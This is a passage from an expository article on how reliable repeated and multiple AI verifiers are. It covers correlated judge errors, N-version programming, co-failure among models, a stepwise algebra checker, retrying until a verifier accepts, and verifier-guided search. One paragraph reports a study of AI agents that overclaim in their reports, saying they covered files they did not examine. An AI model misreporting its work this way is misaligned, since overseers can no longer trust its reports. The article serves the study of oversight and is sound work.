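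The average α and ρ together determine only the first two rows. Suppose instead that 11.4% of wrong answers always pass and each of the others passes a check 21% of the time. The average α and ρ are both still 0.3, so two checks again give a reliability of 0.867. But ten checks give 0.898 instead of 0.982, and further checks add almost nothing.

### The ceiling

Errors that always pass limit what any number of checks can achieve. If a share *w* of the errors always passes, the others eventually disappear and reliability approaches

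*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

With *p* = 0.5 and *w* = 10%, the limit is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. The checks can multiply the odds by at most 1/*w*, which is 10 here, no matter how many the system adds. The error in the jacket problem would belong to this group if the verifier shared the solver's misconception.

A better solver raises the limit. With 90% of answers correct and *w* still at 10%, the limit is 98.9%. But Zhou and colleagues found that stronger solvers tend to make errors that are harder to catch, so *w* may grow too. If *w* rose to 30%, the limit would be 96.8%.

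An error that almost always passes has nearly the same effect as one that always does. With an α of 0.97, an error has a 74% chance of passing ten checks in a row. In a simulation, Han compared a case where 10% of errors always passed with one where the same share passed 97% of the time. The ceiling was 0.91 in the first case and 1 in the second, but the two looked almost the same with five verdicts per error and could be told apart with fifty.

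### When more checks lower reliability

So far the verifier has accepted every correct answer. Real verifiers reject some, and the rate may vary from one correct answer to another just as α does. The formula becomes

odds after *k* acceptances = prior odds × average of τ^*k* / average of α^*k*

Repeated checks now remove correct answers as well as wrong ones. In Han's example, the wrong answers are the same as before. For the correct answers, τ follows a beta distribution (*a* = 8, *b* = 4) with a mean of 0.67, and few of them pass almost every time. The table starts with 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers.

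| Checks | Correct answers left | Wrong answers left | Reliability | Prediction under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 300 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 462 | 153 | 75.1% | 83.2% |
| 5 | 181 | 49 | 78.7% | 98.2% |
| 10 | 55 | 18 | 75.1% | 99.97% |
| 20 | 10 | 6 | 62.3% | almost 100% |

Reliability peaks at five checks. The fifth check accepts 75.0% of the remaining correct answers and 74.2% of the remaining wrong ones, so it helps slightly. The sixth accepts 76.5% and 77.7%, which lowers the odds that an accepted answer is correct. As more checks are added, reliability increasingly depends on whether more of the answers that pass almost every time are correct or wrong. If more of them are wrong, reliability eventually falls towards zero, even though a single check in this example more than doubles the odds.

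When a system keeps generating new answers until one passes ten checks, the accepted answer still has only a 75.1% chance of being correct if every new answer comes from the same mix of correct and wrong ones. The formula therefore doesn't support Han's suggestion that false rejections only add time in such a system.

*Maestro Order* assumes that spending more on checks never reduces reliability. This holds for a system that weighs all its verdicts correctly, but not for the rule in Han's example, which accepts an answer only if it passes every check. Under the same assumptions, an answer that passes exactly eight of ten checks is correct 81% of the time, more often than one that passes all ten. Accepting any answer that passes at least seven of ten would give 80% reliability and keep 56% of the correct answers. The best unanimous rule uses five checks, which gives 78.7% reliability and keeps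 only 18% of the correct answers.

### What the theory assumes

Han's model gives each answer a single acceptance rate and treats the verdicts on that answer as independent once the rate is fixed. The order of the verdicts therefore does not matter, a property called exchangeability. This assumption is reasonable for repeated runs of one model with the same prompt, but not for a calculator followed by a language-model critic, because an error that nearly always passes one may rarely pass the other.

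The rates must also describe the errors the solver actually makes. Han interprets Tsui's 64.5% blind spot as the share of these errors that self-checking misses, but the figure does not measure that.

Han, an independent researcher, tested the theory only on synthetic data, with 4,000 items per experiment. A model fitted to eight verdicts per item predicted a reliability of 0.954 after five checks, and the true value was 0.953. Because the data followed the theory's own assumptions, this result shows that the fitting method works but not that real verifiers behave this way. Han said in July 2026 that measurements on real solvers and verifiers were still in progress.

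### Repeated verdicts from real models

The closest evidence on how α varies comes from *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025). The two Google researchers asked seven open-weight models whether each of 250 answers agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts, giving 52,500 verdicts.

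On the 150 answers in the balanced set, about half of which were correct, the correlation ρ between repeated verdicts ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Averaging *N* verdicts is equivalent to averaging *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81. With ρ in this range, in the example with an average α of 0.3 and no false rejections, a second check would raise reliability from 76.9% to between 77.8% and 83.7%, compared with 91.7% if the second check were independent.

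Zhang and Martinez also estimated α from the verdicts alone. When they assumed independence, their 95% intervals missed the value based on human labels in all 42 settings. When they let acceptance rates follow a beta distribution, as Han does, the intervals on the balanced set contained that value about 90% of the time. This supports Han's description of how verdicts vary. But the judges compared answers with a key, which is easier than looking for mistakes without one, and Zhang and Martinez did not test the rule requiring every check to accept.

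More recent models can be very consistent too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 runs in which an AI agent had not looked at all the files it was supposed to cover. It decided whether the agent's report admitted this, left it out or claimed otherwise. When Claude judged the same input eight times, all eight verdicts matched for 91.1% of the runs. Repeating the check would therefore rarely have changed the outcome, though this consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were right.

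Repetition does help on some tasks. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) accepted a proof only if none of several checks reported an error. They tested this on 300 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems and scored it by the harmonic mean of τ and the share of wrong proofs rejected. With GPT-5-mini, the score rose from 0.78 for one check to 0.87 for twelve. Taking a majority vote among the checks made almost no difference.

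A single check accepted 92.3% of the correct proofs. If twelve checks were independent, all of them would accept a correct proof only 38% of the time (0.923¹²), which would have limited the score to about 0.55. The actual score was 0.87, so at least 76% of the correct proofs must have passed all twelve checks. The checks therefore tended to wrongly reject the same few proofs, and together they discarded far fewer correct proofs than independent checks would have.

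Some of those rejections were justified. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that the graders had marked correct but GPT-5-mini had rejected in a related procedure. Ten contained critical errors that the graders had missed, six had minor flaws, and only four of the rejections were baseless. In contrast, 18 of 20 rejections by the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B were baseless, so repeated checks by a weak verifier are more likely to reject correct work.

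A related procedure checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini, it scored 0.85, nearly the same as twelve repeated checks of the whole proof, at about a fifth of the cost.

Repeating a check can stop helping almost immediately on harder material. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) combined repeated runs by keeping every error that any run reported. With GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs caught around 90% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*. In 100 mathematics papers with errors that their authors later corrected, eight runs still missed about 40% of the known errors.

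The clearest sign that repeated checks reach a limit came from 16 AI-written solutions to research problems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. When asked directly, GPT-5.5 found 54% of them in one run, and further runs added almost nothing. If the runs had been independent, two would have found 79%. The sample is small, and a language model decided which reported errors matched the referees', but we would expect this result if the same errors kept passing the checks.

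Barkallah and colleagues found more errors by changing the form of the check than by repeating a direct check. In their method, a model rewrites the proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, then checks each module separately. In one olympiad solution, an early result showed only that a set could not contain both *d* and −*d*, but a later lemma used it as if all nonzero elements of the set had the same sign. Placing the two statements next to each other exposed the gap. On the research solutions, a single run of this method found 66% of the errors, more than the repeated direct checks combined, and repeating it raised the figure to 71%.

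## Whether different verifiers fail on different errors

A verifier tends to miss the same errors each time it runs. Adding a different verifier helps only if the new one catches errors that the first one accepts. Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several people write separate versions of each one.

### Programs written independently

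In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the output most of them agree on. The Airbus A310 controlled its wing slats and flaps with a two-program variant, which disconnected the system if the outputs differed too much. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

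The method's reliability calculations assumed that the versions fail independently. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, at least two should then fail together on about three inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already undergone several million tests.

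Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson had examined all occurred at both universities. For example, some programmers checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first failed every time the second did. But a shared fault doesn't always cause shared failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong result when the computer rounds. This fault made each of their programs fail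 between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more programs fail together on only eight inputs.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small application and did not show that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs.

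### Why independent work doesn't give independent failures

People who work separately can still fail on the same inputs, simply because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this into a mathematical model. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of all programmers whose programs would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs gives

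chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independent failures would give only the first term, (average of θ)². The variance is positive whenever inputs differ in difficulty, so programs chosen at random fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never communicate.

When programs find the same inputs difficult, they can fail together far more often than independence predicts. Suppose 60% of programs fail on each input in a difficult 1%, and none fail on the rest. A single program then fails on 0.6% of inputs. Two programs both fail on 0.36%, which is 100 times the 0.0036% that independence predicts. A majority vote among three programs fails on 0.65%, slightly more than a single program, because the majority is usually wrong on the difficult inputs.

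The model also applies to verifiers if the inputs are wrong steps and θ is the share of verifiers that accept a given step. If some errors are harder to spot than others, two verifiers from different companies, trained on entirely different data, would still tend to miss the same errors. Han's model of repeated checks applies the same mathematics to a single verifier.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

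*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much language models' errors overlap when they act as judges. Kohli used nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The main test had 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common human label as correct.

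The nine judges were each wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. The correlation (φ) between two judges' errors averaged 0.391. All nine were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent.

To express φ as a number of votes, compare the judges with a smaller group of independent ones. Score each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and suppose each score has variance *v*. The sum of *k* scores then has variance *kv* from the scores themselves, plus φ*v* for each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of their average:

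*v*(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) / *k*

The average of *n* independent scores has variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes, by the same formula that applied to Zhang and Martinez's repeated verdicts:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation φ of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Five judges with the same correlation are equivalent to 1.95. Adding more judges cannot raise the equivalent number above 1/φ, which is about 2.6.

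A majority vote of all nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On a similar dataset, the best judge was right on 84.2% and the panel on 77.7%. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped.

Choosing judges from different companies reduced the correlation only slightly, from an average φ of about 0.44 to 0.39. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

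Kohli also examined how much of the overlap came from difficult items. He sorted the sentence pairs into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, then simulated judges that voted independently, with the real judges' measured error rates in each group. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more often than the real one. He estimated that shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap, or 13.5% with ten groups instead of three.

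The rest doesn't necessarily come from shared training, because disagreement among people is a rough guide to which items are difficult for language models. An item that people find easy but most language models get wrong counts as easy in Kohli's analysis and as difficult in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

The labels are also open to dispute. For example, "a man is playing a guitar on stage" may not imply that he is performing for an audience, because he might be rehearsing. If all nine judges choose a reasonable answer that most annotators rejected, Kohli's method counts nine correlated errors. But disputed labels probably don't explain the whole result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes. In another test, where the judges chose the better of two responses and the correct choice was fixed in advance, they provided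 1.99 effective votes.

### Three verifiers that look independent in pairs

The number of effective votes describes how much the average verdict varies, not how often every judge is wrong at once. Kohli's nine judges had an average error rate of 32.5%. Two independent judges with that error rate would both be wrong on about 106 of the 1,000 pairs, but all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on only 51.

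The co-failure rate is the share of items on which every member of a group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that correlations between pairs can't determine it. For example, three models might each be wrong on half of the problems, with any two both wrong on a quarter, as if they were independent. All three could still be wrong together on a quarter of the problems, or on none.

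The same is true of three verifiers, A, B and C, that judge wrong answers. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Accepted by, without a shared blind spot | Accepted by, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both columns, each verifier accepts half of the wrong answers and each pair jointly accepts a quarter, so the verdict correlation ρ is zero for every pair. But a system that requires all three verifiers to accept stops every wrong answer in the first column and lets a quarter of them through in the second.

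Suppose half of all answers are correct and the verifiers accept every correct one. With only A and B, 80% of accepted answers are correct in both cases. Adding C raises this to 100% if the three verifiers don't have the shared blind spot. If they do, it stays at 80%, because C accepts every error that A and B both missed. If the verifiers were fully independent, the figure would be 89%. Testing the verifiers in pairs would not show which of these cases applies.

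Chen, of the company KAIKAKU, also measured co-failure among solvers. He tested 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open-weight models, on competition problems from MATH-500. Of the 330 problems that every model answered, all 67 models got the same 17 wrong, a co-failure rate of 5.2%.

Chen used a statistical model to calculate the co-failure rate that the pairwise correlations would predict. In the model, each solver has a hidden score on each problem and fails if the score is too low. The scores follow a joint normal distribution, with correlations chosen to match how often pairs of solvers failed together. The model predicted a co-failure rate of 2.1% with one average correlation for all pairs and 2.3% with a separate correlation for each pair. Both rates amount to seven or eight shared failures, compared with the 17 observed.

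Chen reports that the gap grew as he added models to the group, as we would expect if every model fails on the same few problems. But the co-failure rate is based on only 17 events, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A wrong answer in the key could also look like a co-failure, because every model that solved the problem correctly would be marked wrong. Chen guarded against this in a separate programming test by keeping only problems whose reference solution passed his grader. All 18 models in that test failed the same 5 of the 63 problems (7.9%).

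The answer format had a large effect on whether all the models failed on the same question. On multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong. When he removed the options from 79 of these questions, he found 10 that all 18 models he tested got wrong. A panel of language models graded the free-text answers, so the exact figure is uncertain. One likely reason is that, with many models and few options, at least one model may pick the right option by luck.

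### Wrong answers and false acceptances

Chen's 5.2% doesn't estimate how many errors would pass a panel of verifiers, because it is a share of all problems, while the rate at which verifiers fail together is a share of wrong items. His models were also solving problems rather than judging solutions, and a verifier may accept an answer it would never have produced.

Disagreement between solvers can reveal an error even when all of them are wrong. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 pairs but chose the same wrong label on only 29 of them. On the other 22, the judges disagreed, so a user would have known that at least one was wrong. Verifiers that only accept or reject a step must agree whenever they are all wrong, so their verdicts can't distinguish a wrong step they all accept from a correct one.

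One rejection is enough to stop an error if the system requires every verifier to accept, but if only one of 67 solvers has the right answer, the system still has to identify it. Chen's best single model solved 83.6% of the MATH-500 problems, and a perfect method of choosing among the 67 models' answers would have solved 94.8%. He trained and tested methods for choosing a model on a separate mix of questions, and they achieved almost none of the possible gain.

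Under that rule, adding a verifier that rejects everything reduces the co-failure rate to zero, but the system then accepts no correct answers either. A comparison of panels therefore has to include the true acceptance rate τ.

### Measuring how similar two models are

A developer choosing a second verifier might look for a model whose errors differ from the first's. Counting how often two models agree is misleading, because accurate models agree on every question they both get right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure that corrects for this. It resembles the chance adjustment applied to Kim and colleagues' leaderboards, but replaces chance agreement with the agreement expected from the two models' accuracies if their errors were independent.

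Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would, by chance, both be right on 64% of them and give the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice, so it also detects when two models split their probability between the same options.

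Goel and colleagues found that language-model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. This extends the finding that models favour their own answers. A verifier from another company may therefore still be lenient towards a solver if the two make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues also found that models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' results on shared wrong answers.

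The measure can help rule out a verifier that is too similar to the solver. But it compares only two models at a time, so it can't show how often three or more fail together.

### Adding a reviewer from another company

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested a second reviewer directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. The errors included false facts, contradictions and missing features. Reviewers saw only the finished text, and a program compared the problems they reported with the list of planted errors.

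In the main comparison, one review by Claude found 56 of the errors and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two separate reviews by Claude found a combined 64, or 42.7%. The 14-percentage-point difference was statistically significant.

GPT-5.4 might have helped because it was a different model or because it was a better reviewer. On its own, it found as many errors as the two Claude reviews combined. If its ability was the reason, two GPT-5.4 reviews should find about as many errors as the mixed pair. They found slightly fewer, 76 of 145 compared with 82, on the 29 texts where this comparison was possible. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a real advantage for the mixed pair.

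To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need texts from both models and have each model review both sets. If difference matters, adding a review by Claude to a review of GPT-5.4's texts should help more than adding a second review by GPT-5.4. If only ability matters, adding the better reviewer should help more regardless of which model wrote the text. Song's experiment used only one writer, so it can't separate the explanations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, did no better at reviewing Claude's text than Claude did, which suggests that difference alone isn't enough.

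The two reviewers also tended to miss the same errors. Together they found 85 of the 150 errors, but they would have found about 96 if their misses had been independent. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 87 (58.0%).

The headline figures may be high by chance. Song ran the Claude review three times, and it found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Depending on which runs are combined, the mixed pair found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and two Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%, so both headline figures are at the top of their ranges.

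The measurements have other weaknesses:

- Nobody checked by hand whether the matching program was right. It could credit a reviewer for naming the correct line without identifying the error.
- In the main comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, while the error descriptions were in Korean. The program may have missed correct findings in those reviews, which would make Claude look worse.
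- The records of Claude's reviews did not include its original output, so Song could not verify them. He excluded one run of a different kind of self-review because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them.
- Only about 30% of the problems that the reviewers reported matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real, but a second reviewer probably adds false alarms as well.

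The errors were also planted. An outside reviewer might be more useful for natural errors, since any tendency of a model to miss its own mistakes matters only for those.

### A different model or different evidence

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all the versions come from the same population, so every version finds the same inputs difficult. Two verifiers that work in different ways may find different errors difficult. If α₁ and α₂ are their chances of accepting a particular error, then

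chance that both accept = average α₁ × average α₂ + covariance of α₁ and α₂

When two verifiers are drawn from the same population, the covariance equals the variance of θ, so it can't be negative. It can be negative when the verifiers come from two different methods, and in that case they both miss the same error less often than independent verifiers would.

For example, suppose half of a solver's errors are slips and half are misconceptions, and a language-model critic accepts 10% of the slips and 90% of the misconceptions. The table gives three possible second verifiers. Each accepts half of all errors on its own, and within each kind of error its verdicts are independent of the critic's.

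| Second verifier | Slips it accepts | Misconceptions it accepts | Errors that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another critic with the same weakness | 10% | 90% | 41% |
| A check that is equally good at both kinds | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| A check with the opposite weakness | 90% | 10% | 9% |

A developer who compared only their average error rates would see no difference between these three.

Running a program or substituting an answer into the original problem can provide this kind of variety, because the result doesn't depend on whether an explanation sounds plausible. In the jacket problem, for example, substitution exposes the error even if every critic shares the solver's misconception.

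But using a program doesn't guarantee different evidence. If the solver writes its own test for the jacket problem, it might divide its answer of $144 by 1.2, get the $120 in the problem and confirm the wrong answer. The program's arithmetic is correct, but the test repeats the solver's misconception. Konstantinou and colleagues found a similar effect in software, where models that had seen a faulty program wrote tests that detected fewer of its faults. A useful check has to get its test or its expected result from a source that the solver's mistake hasn't affected, such as the original problem statement.

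Kohli, Chen and Song did not compare a second model with execution or substitution on the same natural errors, so we can't tell from their experiments how much more a check based on a different kind of evidence would catch. Execution and substitution also can't catch some errors, such as a missing premise. For those, a second model may be the only automatic check available, and Song's results suggest that its ability as a reviewer matters at least as much as which company made it.

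## What happens when verdicts steer the reasoning

Many systems use verdicts to decide what the model writes next, which partial solutions to keep, or which examples to train a model on. This gives the model a chance to repair its mistakes, but it can also fill the output with errors the verifier misses.

### From a verdict to an action

A system can act on a rejection in five common ways. In each, it treats an error that the verifier missed as correct work.

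| Method | What the system does after a rejection | What happens when the verifier misses an error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewinding | Deletes the text after the failed step and lets the model continue from there | Later steps build on the error |
| Pruning a search | Drops a partial solution and extends others | The search extends a wrong solution and may drop a right one |
| Retrying | Generates a new answer | The system stops and returns the wrong answer |
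| Escalating | Sends the question to a stronger, more expensive model | The user gets the cheap model's wrong answer |
| Training on rejected answers | Trains the model on a corrected version | The error never becomes a training example |

### An algebra checker that interrupts the model

The best evidence for steering comes from the algebra checker that Elimelech and colleagues at the Technion in Israel described in November 2026. It works while the model is still writing:

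1. After each new piece of text, the program looks for newly completed equations. It splits a chain such as *a* = *b* = *c* into *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*.
2. It skips equations that probably aren't claims. If one side is a single variable, as in *x* = θ/*A*, the equation is probably a definition. If the two sides contain different variables, as in *x*² + 2*x* + 1 = 0, it is probably a condition to solve.
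3. It compares the values of the two sides on an ordinary processor, while the model continues on the graphics processor.
4. If the values differ, the system stops the model and deletes everything after the false equation. The equation itself stays. The system then adds a note, phrased as the model's own thought, which gives the two values and proposes to redo the step. It does this at most three times per question.

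The note contains neither the right equation nor a new approach, so the model has to find the repair itself.

The test used 2,700 easy-to-intermediate problems in symbolic mathematics. Three open-weight models solved each problem five times with the checker and five times without it.

| Model | Correct without checker | Correct with checker | Answers flagged | Gain among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
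| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53–55% | 10.2 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41–42% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 6.0 points |

Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points overall, and answers became only 6–7% longer. To find the source of the gains, Elimelech and colleagues ran the same detection rule over the finished answers from the unchecked runs, then compared checked and unchecked runs separately for flagged and unflagged answers. Accuracy rose by 6.0 to 10.2 points among flagged answers and did not change measurably among the rest. For Qwen3-30B, a gain of 10.2 points on about 54% of answers accounts for 5.5 of the 5.6 points.

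Qwen3-30B gained most on problems that it could solve but often didn't. Elimelech and colleagues grouped problems by the number of correct answers in four unchecked runs and measured accuracy on the fifth. Accuracy rose by 8.4 to 8.8 points on problems with one to three correct answers, which accounted for about 82% of the total gain. The number of problems solved in all five runs rose from 796 to 958 for Qwen3-30B, but only from 254 to 255 for the much weaker Qwen3-4B.

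Between 21% and 51% of the wrong answers that contained a detected violation came out right when the checker intervened. Some of these would have come out right on any second attempt, so the gains of 6.0 to 10.2 points are a better measure of the checker's effect. Even those gains may not come entirely from locating the error, because the note begins with "Wait", and Tsui found that this word alone can prompt a model to correct itself. The experiment compared only checked and unchecked runs, so it can't separate the effect of the two numbers in the note from the effect of the interruption.

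The checker's design makes it miss many errors. It ignores claims in prose, and because it checks each equation on its own, it passes correct calculations that use the wrong numbers, like those in the jacket trace. The lack of context also causes false alarms. The equation √(4*x*²) = 2*x* is true in a problem about positive numbers, but it fails if the program substitutes a negative number.

### Corrections that models make on their own

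Models trained for extended reasoning already stop to check their own work. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens and whether it helps. They split 1,260 traces into short steps and labelled how the steps relate, for example where one supports, checks or contradicts an earlier one. The three reasoning models in the study (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B) checked intermediate steps about 19 times per trace and a final answer about six times.

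Explicit corrections tended to improve the steps they replaced. Of the original steps, 64% were correct, compared with 84% of the replacements. The replacements also contributed to a correct final answer more often (20% compared with 5%). But since most of the original steps were correct, the models often "corrected" steps that were already right.

Language models produced most of these labels, including those for which steps were correct. If the judging model shared a misconception with the solver, it would have labelled the resulting error as correct. People annotated 31 other traces from start to finish and checked samples of the automatic labels.

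Lee and colleagues also traced what happened to each wrong step in the reasoning models' work. Of these steps, 79.6% played no part in any final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. Rewinding at every wrong step would therefore often interrupt work that the model was about to drop, and discarding every trace that contains a wrong step would lose many correct answers.

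These results concern corrections within a trace, so they don't show that a model can judge its own finished answers. In Jin and colleagues' correction loop, having the model judge its finished answers lowered accuracy.

### Retrying until the verifier accepts

When the algebra checker wrongly accepts an equation, the equation stays in the trace, as it would have without the checker. But a system that retries until the verifier accepts an answer favours answers that pass, including those with errors the verifier can't detect.

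Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a problem are correct, and the verifier has τ = 0.9 and α = 0.3. Each attempt can end in three ways:

- The verifier accepts a correct answer (0.2 × 0.9 = 18%).
- The verifier accepts a wrong answer (0.8 × 0.3 = 24%).
- The verifier rejects the answer, and the model tries again (58%).

Accepted answers are correct 42.9% of the time (18/42). More retries make the system more likely to return an answer, but they don't change this share.

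| Attempts allowed | Correct answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Nothing returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 24.0% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 34.5% | 46.0% | 19.5% |
| 10 | 42.7% | 56.9% | 0.4% |

When problems differ in difficulty, retrying also makes the accepted answers less reliable. Suppose the verifier is the same, but the model is right 80% of the time on half of the problems and 5% of the time on the other half. Of the answers accepted on the first attempt, 69% are correct. By the fifth attempt, nearly all the easy problems have an accepted answer, so almost all the remaining problems are hard, and only 16% of the answers accepted at that point are correct. With unlimited retries, the share of all accepted answers that are correct falls to 53%.

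This is why the best number of attempts can be very small even if we ignore the computation used. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the first attempt in this example has a positive expected value, but the second has a slightly negative one.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in programming. They used the tests from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs with a much larger set of hidden tests. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models and high penalties it was zero.

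For several models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o. Such a model can't match GPT-4o through any number of retries. The models in that study are now old, but the argument applies to any pair of models and any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers. Much of the measured effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the accuracy that retrying can reach.

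Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs from weaker models were more often wrong. This is compatible with the evidence that verifiers catch weak models' errors more easily, because weak models also make more errors. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and the verifier accepts 12% of its errors, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and the verifier accepts 55% of its errors. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers from both (τ = 0.9), 35% of the weak model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 13% of the strong model's.

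### Searching for the highest score

Beam search applies verdicts after every step. The system keeps a few partial solutions, generates several possible next steps for each, scores them all with a verifier and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

Choosing the highest-scoring step becomes riskier as the number of candidates grows. Suppose 1% of proposed steps are wrong but score higher than any correct step. The search picks one of these steps whenever the pool contains one, which happens 3.9% of the time with four candidates and 63% of the time with 100.

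By 2025, researchers had seen search guided by a verifier do better than plain repeated sampling when the system could generate only a few solutions, but fall behind when it could generate more, mainly because the verifier selected the wrong candidates.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tried to calculate how large the pool can usefully be. In their model, each score is the candidate's true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ. One candidate is correct, and its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. The best score among many wrong candidates usually belongs to one with lucky noise, and this luck grows with the size of the pool. It cancels the correct candidate's advantage at a pool size of about

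*n* = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is between two and three candidates if Δ equals σ, about eight if Δ is twice σ, and about 91 if Δ is three times σ. A modest improvement in the verifier therefore allows a much wider search.

The derivation assumes that every pool contains exactly one correct candidate, so the share of correct candidates shrinks as the pool grows. If that share stayed the same, larger pools would give better results even with this kind of noise, because a very high score would be strong evidence that a step is correct. So when wider search does worse in practice, random noise is probably not the whole explanation. Some wrong steps may score highly every time, as they would if the verifier had the same systematic error that produced them.

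Whether a wider search improves accuracy can depend on how the steps are scored. Dalal and colleagues ran beam search with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. When they scored steps by how predictable the text was to the model generating it, keeping four partial solutions instead of one gave no model a real gain and lowered accuracy for two of them, by 3.9 and 5.4 percentage points. When a process reward model scored the steps, the same change raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. They didn't test wider searches, so the results don't show where the process reward model's limit lies.

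*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a limit beyond which more guided search lowered accuracy on some problems. The study paired a small mathematics model with a process reward model trained on competition mathematics. Beam search raised accuracy on the MATH competition problems from 70.6% to 77.4%, but lowered it on science questions from 56.0% to 44.8%. Its average over five benchmarks was 46.0%, compared with 47.9% for a single unguided answer, although it generated about 34 times as much text. In smaller tests, results on science questions began to fall once the search used three partial solutions with three candidates each, while results on olympiad problems began to fall at about five.

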